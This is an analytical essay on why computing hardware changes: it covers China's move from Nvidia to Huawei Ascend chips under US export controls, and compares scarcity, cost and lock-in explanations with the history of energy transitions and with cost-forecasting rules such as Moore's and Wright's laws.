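Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing time did not count as an export. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips supplied 24% of China's AI computing and smuggled ones 22%. Renting may have supplied more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's own computing, so that rented chips would supply about 38% of the total. These shares are imprecise because nobody knows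 how much computing China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

In November 2026 the US extended its export controls to rented computing. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than training a leading model requires. The rule also added a licence requirement for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore.

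The new rule's first effects suggest that Chinese developers had depended on rented chips. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the rule may delay the model until 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million lease of data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

### Whether scarcity forced the switch

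There is a strong case that Chinese companies use Huawei's Ascend chips for inference because foreign chips are scarce. Huawei expected to earn about $12 billion from Ascend chips in 2026, mostly in China, and few companies elsewhere buy them. If price and quality had been enough to win these Chinese customers, Huawei would probably have won some of them before the controls, and more customers abroad. Sales abroad are an imperfect comparison, though, because the US warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach its export rules, and Huawei has few chips to spare.

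Prices also rose, as they would in a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers had not come to prefer Huawei's Ascend chips, and they tried to return to Nvidia whenever they could. Besides asking for H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that the US rules allow. At list price these would cost over $35 billion, about three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year.

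Chinese buyers therefore changed hardware less than Huawei's sales suggest. They use Ascend where it works well enough, mostly for inference, and try to keep Nvidia's chips for training. In December 2025 a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud said that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for training. Beijing accepts this split, and in July 2026 officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

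The United States created China's shortage of AI chips, but by late 2026 the Chinese government was responsible for much of it. It kept the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of mainland China because it did not want to depend on American technology, and four years of changing American rules had given it good reason to worry. A B300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so those chips were equivalent to roughly 240,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the whole year.

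Some members of the Trump administration hoped that selling H200s would weaken Huawei by taking its customers, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, opposed the sales and called such chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". McGuire's side has the better argument in the short run, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so H200s would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's Ascend chips. The sales could still hurt Huawei later, once it makes enough chips that losing customers would reduce its sales. Beijing has considered preventing this by requiring companies to buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200.

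## Scarcity against quality, convenience and cost

Chinese companies moved to Ascend because laws kept them from the chips they preferred. No other hardware change so far has had such a clear cause. Some writers nevertheless think scarcity, in the form of an exhausted technology, explains almost every change in computing since 1900. Economic historians of energy, by contrast, have concluded that people usually abandoned fuels for something cheaper or better.

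### When a technology runs out of room

*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), gives the best-known version of the exhaustion view. He argues that a way of computing improves exponentially "until the method exhausts its potential", and that a new method then takes over. He counts five methods so far: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. His evidence is a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, based on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. He estimates that this amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

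In a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil used vacuum tubes to explain how he thinks one computing technology replaces another. Engineers shrank the tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, radios and other small products already used transistors, so a replacement was available. He added that people work harder on the next technology once they can see that the current one is nearing its end.

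The graph is weak evidence that computing methods were replaced because they had run out of room to improve. If they had, growth should have slowed before every change, but Kurzweil found that it sped up. However, the graph has only about one machine every two years, so it could miss a short pause. Tubes in computers also seem to have been replaced more because so many were needed than because they were hard to shrink. ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, had more than 17,000 tubes, and New Space Economy's *The long tug of war between computing power and energy* (2026) reports that failures kept it idle for long stretches of its early life.

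Kurzweil's point about research has better support. The historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a situation in which engineers expect a technology that still works well to fail later, so they look for a replacement. His example was the jet engine. Between the mid-1920s and the mid-1940s, piston engines became ten times as powerful and aircraft speeds doubled to 400 miles an hour. Scientists had meanwhile worked out that propellers would fail near the speed of sound, about 770 miles an hour, and some engineers began working on jets.

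*Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to an IBM project that ran from 1964 to 1983. IBM hoped to build computers up to 100 times as fast by using superconducting switches, which work only near absolute zero. In the 1970s physicists warned that semiconductors were close to a plateau, but semiconductors kept improving and IBM gave up the project. The expectation that semiconductors would reach a limit motivated almost twenty years of research, but customers never had a reason to switch. De Liso and colleagues also ask whether the threat from IBM encouraged chip makers to improve semiconductors faster. Historians call this kind of response the sailing-ship effect, after the idea that sailing ships improved when steamships began to compete with them.

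A technical limit can also lead engineers to fix the old technology rather than replace it. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (Etiemble, 2022) compares several limits in the history of chips. Chip makers replaced bipolar circuits, which drew current all the time, with CMOS. When CMOS transistors began to leak current, Intel changed their shape and reduced the leakage about tenfold.

Several new technologies in computing replaced older ones without the at least tenfold gain in performance that Etiemble thinks is necessary. IBM's transistorised 7090 was about five times as fast as its tube predecessor, and the first CMOS mainframes were slower than the bipolar ones. Both ran existing programs, so customers gave up little by switching. A tenfold requirement is more plausible when users have to rewrite their software. Even then, GPUs had only a three- or fourfold lead over well-programmed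 CPUs, though many researchers gained more in practice.

### Expensive inputs and the direction of invention

Economists have a more general theory of how scarcity affects technology, called induced innovation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, encourage labour-saving machines. W. E. G. Salter later objected that a company gains as much from saving a dollar on a cheap input as on an expensive one. A high price is therefore a reason to save on an input only if it makes larger or easier savings possible.

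Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) shows that scarcity can push invention in either direction. If an input is scarce, the goods made with it sell for more, so it pays to make that input more productive. But a scarce input also has fewer users, so an invention that improves it has a smaller market. With existing technology held fixed, the reward for improving input A instead of input B is proportional to

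(supply of A / supply of B)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and halving the supply of A doubles the relative reward for improving it. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and halving the supply of A lowers that reward by about 29%. Inventors therefore try to save a scarce input if it is hard to replace, and turn to the alternative if it is easy to replace.

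### What people wanted from energy

Roger Fouquet, an economist at the London School of Economics, observes that people want fuel for the light, heat, power and transport it provides. He calls these energy services. The price of a service depends on both the price of the fuel and the efficiency of the equipment that uses it.

Lighting shows why this matters. At the beginning of the twentieth century, a unit of energy cost more as electricity than as gas. But electric lamps turned energy into light six times as efficiently, according to Fouquet (2015), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*. Electric light therefore became cheaper once

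price of electricity / price of gas < 6

Consumers then switched from gas to electricity because it gave them cheaper light, even though the energy itself cost more. Gas had not run out, and gas lamps were still improving, from 130 lumen-hours (a measure of the amount of light) per kilowatt-hour in the late 1820s to 870 by 1916. The IBM 7090 sold for a similar reason. It cost more to rent than the 709 but did each calculation more cheaply.

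*The Slow Search for Solutions* (Fouquet, 2010) reviews changes of energy source between 1500 and 1920 and finds that the main economic reason for them was the chance to produce cheaper or better energy services. A new source usually began with a small group of buyers who would pay extra for some special quality, and their money supported it until it was cheap enough for everyone else. The whole process took more than a hundred years on average, including nearly fifty for the spread to ordinary users.

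Scarcity still mattered in past energy transitions. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, suggests that sudden rises in energy prices may have started some transitions, although the price of the service ultimately decided them. He also finds that declining industries can delay a transition. According to The Energy Mix, the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool lists scarce resources among the factors that could speed up future transitions.

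Energy transitions are generally slow. The fastest change in a single sector that Fouquet found took thirty years. Vaclav Smil, another historian of energy, measures a transition from a source's introduction until it has a substantial market share. Penn State's *Energy Transitions* gives his example of oil, which took about 50 years from its first commercial production in the 1860s to reach a 10% share. Arnulf Grübler divides a technology's spread into three stages: the core where it starts, a rim of early adopters and a periphery of late ones. Chatham House notes that his work suggests the stages are getting shorter. France moved to nuclear power in only about 15 years.

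No detailed study seems to use this literature to explain changes in computing hardware. Writers more often use computing to explain energy. Nussey (2024), in *How the History of Computers Predicts the Future of Energy*, argues that solar panels and batteries will develop as computers did because they are technologies, not fuels. RMI's *The energy transition is a technological revolution with a deadline* also draws lessons about energy from semiconductors.

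The comparison has limits. Burning coal leaves less coal, but using a chip design does not reduce how much it can be improved. Power stations and pipelines also last for decades, while a data centre replaces its processors every few years, which is probably why computing hardware can change so much faster.

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz objects to the idea that new energy sources have replaced old ones, since people kept using the old ones. His objection also applies to AI chips. Google's first TPU, for example, worked alongside a CPU. Transistors did eliminate vacuum tubes from computers, but accelerators have mostly taken over particular calculations.

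### The cases compared

The table covers the main changes in the six cases. For the Lisp machine, it shows an attempted change that failed.

| Change | Scarcity at the time | What favoured the new hardware | Early buyers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes to transistors | Tube computers near a gradual limit | Speed, cost per calculation, old programs still ran | Hearing-aid makers, armed forces | 12 years from the first transistor to the IBM 7090 |
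| Bipolar to CMOS mainframes | Heat limited bipolar circuits | Cost, simpler cooling, old programs still ran | Makers of battery-powered products | 31 years from invention to IBM's main mainframes |
| Ordinary computers to Lisp machines | None | Speed at first, ease of programming | AI researchers | Failed; workstations caught up by about 1987 |
| CPUs to Bitcoin ASICs | CPUs had slowed, with little effect | Speed, energy use, cost | Bitcoin enthusiasts | 4 years, with GPUs and FPGAs in between |
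| CPUs to GPUs for neural networks | CPUs had slowed | Cost, speed, later CUDA | Gamers | About 10 years from early experiments to general use |
| CPUs to TPUs at Google | CPUs had slowed | Cost per answer | Google | 15 months from project to use |
| Nvidia GPUs to a mix of AI chips | Shortages of chips, memory and power | Cost, bargaining power | Largest AI companies | Still under way |
| Nvidia GPUs to Ascend in China | Access denied by law | Availability, government support | Chinese AI and cloud companies | Under way since 2022; incomplete for training |

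The Lisp machine is the strongest evidence here for the exhaustion view. It was the only failure in the table and the only new hardware that had to compete with CPUs improving at full speed. But gamers adopted GPUs while CPUs were still improving quickly, and IBM's Cell processor failed after CPU improvement had slowed. Slower CPU improvement therefore helps special hardware succeed, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

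The early buyers fit Fouquet's account of energy better than Kurzweil's account of computing. Hearing-aid makers bought expensive transistors because they were small, and watchmakers used slow CMOS because it used less battery power. Neither group was waiting for computers to reach a limit. Gamers likewise paid for the GPUs that AI researchers later used. Google is an exception because it paid for its own chip.

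### The end of Dennard scaling

Exhaustion alone is not enough to make users leave a technology. When Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s, manufacturers put more cores on each chip, and CPUs kept most of their work.

Etiemble explains this choice with two rules of thumb. A core's power use is proportional to its area, but its speed grows only with the square root of its area. A core four times as large uses four times the power but is only twice as fast. Four small cores with the same total area use the same power as the large core, but together they can do twice as much work. Programs that cannot divide their work among several cores gained little, but most of them were no better suited to a GPU and stayed on the CPU.

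The underlying device, the silicon transistor, did not change either. Transistor density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002, according to data in *Moore's Law, past and future*, but growth has levelled off markedly with the newest "2-nanometre" process. Manufacturers responded by giving silicon transistors new shapes. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that no unconventional kind of computing has overtaken silicon despite many attempts, and that computers may stop improving. Kurzweil's theory does not allow for this outcome because it assumes a successor will be available.

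For neural networks, we can roughly estimate how much the slowdown mattered. Suppose a GPU was four times as fast as a CPU in 2008. Nvidia's gaming GPUs became about three times as fast at matrix multiplication over the next four years. If CPUs had continued to improve by 52% a year, they would have become 5.3 times as fast, and the GPU's lead would have shrunk from 4 times to 2.3 times. At the slower rate of 22% a year, CPUs became 2.2 times as fast, and the GPU's lead grew to 5.4 times.

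By this estimate, the slowdown more than doubled the GPU's advantage by 2012. The true effect was probably smaller, because the 22% comes from a general benchmark, and extra cores and wider vector instructions sped up CPUs more on matrix calculations. The slowdown therefore affected how many researchers switched to GPUs and how soon, but GPUs would have been ahead without it.

### Google in 2013 and China since 2022

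Google projected that voice search would double its data centres. It could have bought the CPUs at a high price, so the problem was cost more than scarcity. Acemoglu's theory helps to explain why it designed a chip instead. The large amount of expected work made a more efficient chip worth designing, as a large market would. The slowdown in CPU improvement also made relying on CPUs more expensive. By 2016 Nvidia's inference chips were catching up with the TPU, and Google could have moved its inference to them if it had only wanted to escape stagnant CPUs. It kept designing TPUs, which suggests that it expected its own chips to keep saving it money.

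China fits the scarcity view much better, since buyers elsewhere mostly reject Ascend and Chinese buyers go back to Nvidia when they can. The direction of Chinese engineering also fits Acemoglu's formula. Ascend can replace Nvidia's chips fairly well in inference, and Huawei and DeepSeek have worked to make it run large models better. It is a poorer substitute in training, so companies have a reason to get as much as possible from each Nvidia chip. DeepSeek trained R1 cheaply on Nvidia hardware. But Salter's objection applies here, because DeepSeek would have wanted to cut its training costs even with plenty of chips.

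Even in China, scarcity explains only part of the switch. Training has moved much less, because a ban on Nvidia could not make Ascend good at it.

### When scarcity acts through cost

Scarcity and cost are hard to separate because each kind of scarcity can raise costs. A technology rarely stops improving altogether, but the next improvement usually becomes more expensive. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, the cost of a leading-edge chip factory rose by 11% a year over 25 years, while the chip market grew by about 5% a year. The number of manufacturers with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16. Shortages and bans raise prices too, as they did on China's unofficial market for Nvidia servers.

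If every disadvantage counts as a cost, then cost can explain any choice of chip, which makes it useless as an explanation. It is more useful to ask whether the old option changed or the new one did. Bitcoin miners left GPUs because ASICs were far better, while Chinese companies turned to Ascend because their access to Nvidia chips got worse. For neural networks, both options changed, as GPUs improved quickly and CPU progress slowed.

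Buyers who switched because of a shortage or ban should return to the old chip when the shortage or ban ends. If they switched because the old chip had stopped improving quickly, a breakthrough that made it improve quickly again should bring them back. Neither event should matter much to buyers who switched simply because the new chip was cheaper or better. Buyers who have already rewritten their software or signed long contracts may stay with the new chip whatever their reason for switching.

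Better hardware can also cause scarcity. In Britain in the 1870s and 1880s, a 10% fall in the price of lighting or transport raised its use by around 15%, according to Fouquet. That would raise total spending by about 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). If demand for AI responds similarly, cheaper computing will lead companies to spend more on chips, and factories may struggle to keep up. Strong demand also made the IBM 7090 and Nvidia's H100 scarce, so their scarcity cannot explain why buyers left the old hardware.

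### Why a better chip can lose

Buyers sometimes stay with an inferior technology because so many others use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur described how this can happen in a paper of 1989. Suppose that chip A would be worth d dollars more to a buyer than chip B if neither had any other users. Each other user adds r dollars to the value of a chip, for example by writing software for it. The buyer then chooses B if

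r × (number of B users − number of A users) > d

In a hypothetical case, a company values technology A at $2 million more than B before counting users, and each user adds $100 to a technology's value. The company will still choose B if B has over 20,000 more users than A. Its choice increases B's lead, which gives the next buyer a stronger reason to choose B. B is locked in once its lead is so large that even the buyers who like A best choose B. Arthur showed that small accidents early on can decide which technology becomes locked in.

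Paul David gave the standard example in 1985. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. *Path dependence in energy systems and economic development* (Fouquet, 2016) adds VHS videotapes and the pressurised-water nuclear reactor, which became dominant through a series of historical coincidences. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. Their objection applies to chips too, since a popular product may have won because it was better. Someone who bought Nvidia's H100 instead of AMD's MI300X may have been locked in by CUDA or may have chosen the chip that worked better in practice.

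Lock-in is clearer in CPUs. DEC's Alpha was among the fastest processors of the 1990s, but it could not directly run the huge amount of software written for Intel's chips. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) lists the Alpha and Intel's own Itanium among the expensive failures of dramatic innovation. It adds that a big change can succeed if circumstances change enough, which they often do in computing because costs fall so quickly.

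Lock-in also affects which programs people write. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that specialised hardware makes it increasingly expensive for researchers to pursue ideas that do not suit it. If they avoid such ideas, there are fewer new programs that might run better on a rival chip. Lock-in is weakest where users need little software, as in Bitcoin mining, or where a common layer such as PyTorch handles the chip-specific details for the programmer.

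A worse product can also win. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen described small disk drives that held less data and cost more per megabyte than larger ones. Makers of large computers did not want them, but makers of desktop computers did, because the drives were small and the price per drive was low. The established drive companies listened to their best customers and neglected the new market. The small drives then improved until they were good enough for the larger computers, a pattern Christensen called disruption.

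CMOS followed much of this pattern. It began as a slow technology for watches, improved in mass-market chips and entered mainframes before it was as fast as bipolar circuits. However, IBM, the leading mainframe maker, switched to CMOS itself, so it survived the replacement of bipolar circuits. Clusters of slower but cheaper processors similarly displaced vector supercomputers.

GPUs fit Christensen's theory less well. They came from a cheap consumer market, but when researchers began using them for neural networks, they were already faster than CPUs at the main calculations. Researchers accepted small memories and difficult programming in return for that speed. A CPU maker applying disruption theory would have watched for a cheap chip that was slowly becoming good enough for its customers, but the GPU was already good enough for neural networks, though it lacked convenient software.

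## How far changes of hardware can be predicted

Simple statistical rules can predict fairly well how fast performance per dollar will improve, with errors of a known size. Forecasts of which kind of chip will deliver the improvement have a much worse record. In 2005, for example, a forecaster could have estimated the price of computing ten years later without guessing that neural networks would run on graphics chips.

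### Two rules for falling costs

Forecasters use a broad version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found a different pattern in aircraft production. Cost fell by the same percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubled. With t for years and Q for cumulative output, the rules are

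Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−μt)

Wright's law: cost = B × Q^(−w)

The forecaster fits the constants A, B, μ and w to past data. If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%.

Under Moore's law, costs fall at a steady rate over time, regardless of how much is produced. Under Wright's law, they fall because manufacturers learn by making more, so large orders speed up progress. In practice the two usually give the same forecast. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = w × g, where μ is the rate at which costs fall and w is the exponent in Wright's law. For example, if cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, both laws predict a fall of about 11% a year. If cumulative output began to double every year instead, Wright's law would predict a fall of 20% a year, while Moore's law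 would still predict 11%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from memory chips to beer. For each technology, they fitted every rule to the data available in an earlier year and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close behind because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A rule based only on annual output did worse over short periods, which suggests that manufacturers cut costs through experience as well as scale. Another rule, which combined time and cumulative output, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

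Forecast errors grow the further ahead the forecast is made. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, give or take a factor of about five.

Wright's law is harder to use for a real forecast than Moore's law, because the forecaster must also predict output. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested it on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using actual later output instead of forecasts, as is common in such tests. They also point out that lower prices can increase output, rather than the reverse, because people buy more. Moore's law is therefore good enough for someone who expects current trends to continue. But a government deciding whether to subsidise chip production needs Wright's law,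 and can rely on it only if producers really do cut costs by learning from production.

### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far forecasts from Moore's law should miss. They treat cost as a random walk, in which each year brings the average fall plus a random shock, and later years do not cancel the shock. For the natural logarithm of cost, the expected squared error is

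K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. When they tested the formula on 53 technologies, the real squared errors were about twice as large, because good years tend to follow good years.

The table applies their corrected formula to a forecast ten years ahead, using the rates and shocks they measured. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the typical error.

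| | Average fall in cost per year | Expected fall over ten years | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 90-fold | factor of 6.2 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 330-fold | factor of 5.3 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.1 |

A forecast for transistors would therefore range from a 47-fold to a 470-fold fall. Even the lower figure is a far larger change than would be normal for solar panels over ten years. Fast-improving technologies were generally harder to forecast than slow ones. Over periods longer than 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the rule predicted. Experts have not clearly done better. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

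A trend's rate can also change. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include those caused by such changes, so their margins already allow for the usual number of them.

### The trend for AI chips

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives this rate. The rate is almost the same as the 48% a year for CPUs at the peak of Moore's law, although the CPU figure comes from a price index and the AI figure from the chips' advertised peak speeds.

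The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Over five years, performance per dollar would multiply by 7.3 at the central rate, 4.7 at the lower rate and 12.6 at the upper rate. Even this range is probably too narrow. With only about three years of data, the term for misjudging the trend in Farmer and Lafond's formula is 25/3, or 8.3, which is larger than the term for future shocks, 5.

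Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extending the early trend would have given a total rise of about 17% by the end of 2025, but the actual rise was about 150%.

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 forecast that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow by 32% a year. She said this was probably the least informed part of her forecast. For the following twenty years, she attributed a factor of three to better transistors, a factor of six to design choices for AI, such as lower precision, and the rest to cheaper production once designs stopped changing so quickly. Progress so far has been faster than she assumed, but the observed and assumed rates cover different periods and measure performance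 differently.

*Transformative AI and Compute* also argues that Moore's law is useful within one era of hardware but misses changes of architecture, such as the one from CPUs to GPUs. Price trends have the same limitation. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in the third quarter of 2025, yet companies spent $23.4 billion on the GB300 and $3.0 billion on the TPU. Part of the difference is an artefact, because Epoch AI counts what Google paid its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charged its customers. Still, even a forecaster who knew each chip's performance per dollar exactly could not have predicted buyers' choices from it.

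Farmer and Lafond offer a way to calculate the odds that one technology will undercut another. Suppose a new kind of chip costs three times as much as a GPU for the same work. Both improve by an average of 49% a year, with the shocks typical of technologies that improve this fast, and the forecaster has ten years of prices for each. The new chip then has about a one-in-three chance of being cheaper ten years later. This estimate is probably too high, because the calculation treats the shocks as independent, while chips from the same factories share many of them. The method also can't be used for kinds of chips that nobody has sold yet, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

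### Superconductors and gallium arsenide

People have made hopeful forecasts about superconducting computers for over sixty years. A superconductor carries current without resistance, but the materials used in these computers have to be cooled close to absolute zero. Engineers at General Electric and other companies first tried the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field of one wire stops another from superconducting. Most gave up in the early 1960s. Physics Today's *Between research and development* quotes one General Electric participant who "could see the end of cryotrons" once he understood that silicon circuits worked at room temperature.

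IBM's superconducting project of 1964 to 1983 used a better device, the Josephson junction, which consists of two superconductors with a very thin insulating layer between them. A small current crosses the layer without any voltage, but when the current exceeds a threshold, a voltage appears. The junction makes this change in a few trillionths of a second and uses very little energy.

The device itself worked. After IBM had left the field, a Japanese government laboratory claimed to have built a complete small computer from 26,000 junctions on four chips. Tech Monitor reported that the computer ran a billion instructions a second on a fraction of the power of a comparable conventional machine. IBM had mainly misjudged how far silicon would improve in twenty years.

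The same thing happened again on a smaller scale. HPCwire's *How the US Could Achieve Superconducting Supercomputing in Five Years* (2014) described an American research programme that planned a small working model of a superconducting computer. The most efficient silicon supercomputer of the time did 5.27 billion calculations per joule, so a machine doing a billion billion calculations a second would have drawn about 190 megawatts. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted such a machine to draw 20 to 67 megawatts. Five years later there was no superconducting supercomputer. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed a billion billion calculations a second on about 21 megawatts, using ordinary silicon CPUs and GPUs.

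Gallium arsenide was a stronger candidate to replace silicon, because it works at room temperature and electrons move through it several times faster than through silicon. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for the Cray-3. Work began in 1988, with a target of about 16 billion calculations a second, 12 times the speed of the Cray-2. Cray's new company delivered only one Cray-3, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. His former company had reached the Cray-3's target peak speed in 1991 with the C90, which used 16 silicon processors.

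Gallium arsenide was hard to manufacture. Its wafers are brittle and expensive, and it does not grow a protective oxide as good as silicon's. It is also badly suited to CMOS, because CMOS needs two opposite types of transistor and only one type is fast in gallium arsenide. It did find a large market in the radio circuits of mobile phones, where a few very fast transistors are enough.

### Forecasts about silicon itself

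Forecasters who expected silicon's rivals to win had underestimated silicon, but the chip industry was too optimistic about clock speeds. In its joint roadmap of 2001, the industry predicted that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at about 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and almost 29 gigahertz in 2016. The fastest desktop processors of 2016 ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz.

The roadmap, like the forecast of a 10-gigahertz Pentium 4, assumed that voltages would keep falling. Forecasts of the number of transistors were much more accurate, because that trend did not depend on voltage in the same way. Performance per dollar is even safer to forecast, because engineers can raise it in many ways. When clock speeds stalled, they added cores, then matrix units and lower precision.

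Thompson and Spanuth's article on the decline of general-purpose computing cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that factories would produce 5-nanometre chips at scale by 2026. TSMC was already doing so in 2020, before the article appeared. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, which is otherwise pessimistic about progress, reports that TSMC has since moved on to "2-nanometre" chips. It adds that such names are now mostly marketing, since the transistors are closer to 45 nanometres across.

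The other claim is that the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. Thompson and Spanuth reached this result by extending the trends of the time, in which the fixed costs of a new process grew by 13% a year and the chip market by 5%. They used it to show that those trends could not last, and did not present it as what they expected to happen. They concluded that manufacturers would have to slow down sharply within about ten years.

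The calculation was wrong about the size of the market. Chip sales rose from $343 billion in 2016 to about $630 billion in 2024, or 8% a year, and AI has pushed them up further since. In 2026 Samsung and Intel were still competing with TSMC at the leading edge, although TSMC made most of the best AI chips. The range runs until 2032, so there could still be a single leading-edge manufacturer by then.

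Thompson and Spanuth's broader prediction of a fast lane and a slow lane was more accurate. They based it on a mechanism that was already at work, and they did not have to name the winning device or the year.

### Optical chips

Current proposals to replace digital silicon are more radical than the inference chips from Groq and Cerebras, which still use ordinary transistors as switches. The newsletter Quantum Frontier explains that a digital chip spends energy forcing a noisy transistor to behave like a perfect 0 or 1. The alternatives use a physical process to do the calculation directly. Designs further from digital logic might save more energy, but they also require rebuilding more design tools and software. The newsletter's writer has co-written a paper on such chips, so she is not neutral, but she says openly that most of them are at an early stage.

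In an optical processor, the input numbers set the strength of beams of light. Components on the chip weaken or combine the beams according to the weights, and detectors measure the totals. The multiplication happens as the light passes through them, without any transistors switching.

The rest of the computer is still digital, so the chip has to convert every input into light and every result back into a digital number. A grid for 128 inputs and 128 outputs does 16,384 multiplications and needs 256 conversions, one for every 64 multiplications. A larger grid does more multiplications per conversion, but it also accumulates more noise and more errors from imperfect parts.

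Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the energy a converter uses, or more than doubles it. The exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers can take up to 23 bits, so designers usually read out far fewer and accept the rounding error.

One of the most complete demonstrations of optical computing so far is a processor that the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, an early language model, with results close to those of digital chips. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 1.4 trillion per watt, based on 990 trillion operations a second at 700 watts. The comparison is rough, because the number formats differ and the H100's power includes its memory, but it gives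 no sign that computing with light saves energy yet.

Size is another obstacle. According to *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors because they cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they carry. The paper still considers optics the most promising alternative, because one component can carry many signals at once in different colours. Optical chips also have no good way to store light, so the weights and intermediate results stay in electronic memory, with the same bandwidth limits as on a GPU.

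### Analog computing in memory

Analog in-memory chips attack the memory problem directly. Each weight is stored as the electrical conductance of a memory cell (how easily it lets current through), and the chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up in the shared wire:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This is the same weighted sum that a column of the TPU's grid calculates, but the weights never move. IBM's experimental chips use phase-change memory, which is made of a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. The American company Mythic uses flash memory and sells its chips for devices outside data centres.

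The main difficulty is accuracy. Temperature, noise and small differences between cells change the currents slightly, and the conductance of phase-change memory drifts over time. In October 2025, researchers at Peking University reported a partial solution in *Nature Electronics*. Their chips used cells with only eight levels of conductance to get an approximate answer, then repeatedly calculated the remaining error and corrected it. They inverted a 16-by-16 matrix to 24-bit precision. The researchers estimate that larger versions could be a thousand times as fast as digital processors, but they measured only the small one. Matrices in language models have thousands of rows, and the repeated corrections reduce the gain in speed.

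Phase-change chips also have limited capacity. An IBM chip from 2023 had 35 million phase-change cells. Even with one cell per weight, a fairly small language model with 8 billion weights would fill about 230 of these chips. Language models also multiply by stored results that change with every token. Phase-change cells are poorly suited to holding these results because they are slow to rewrite and eventually wear out.

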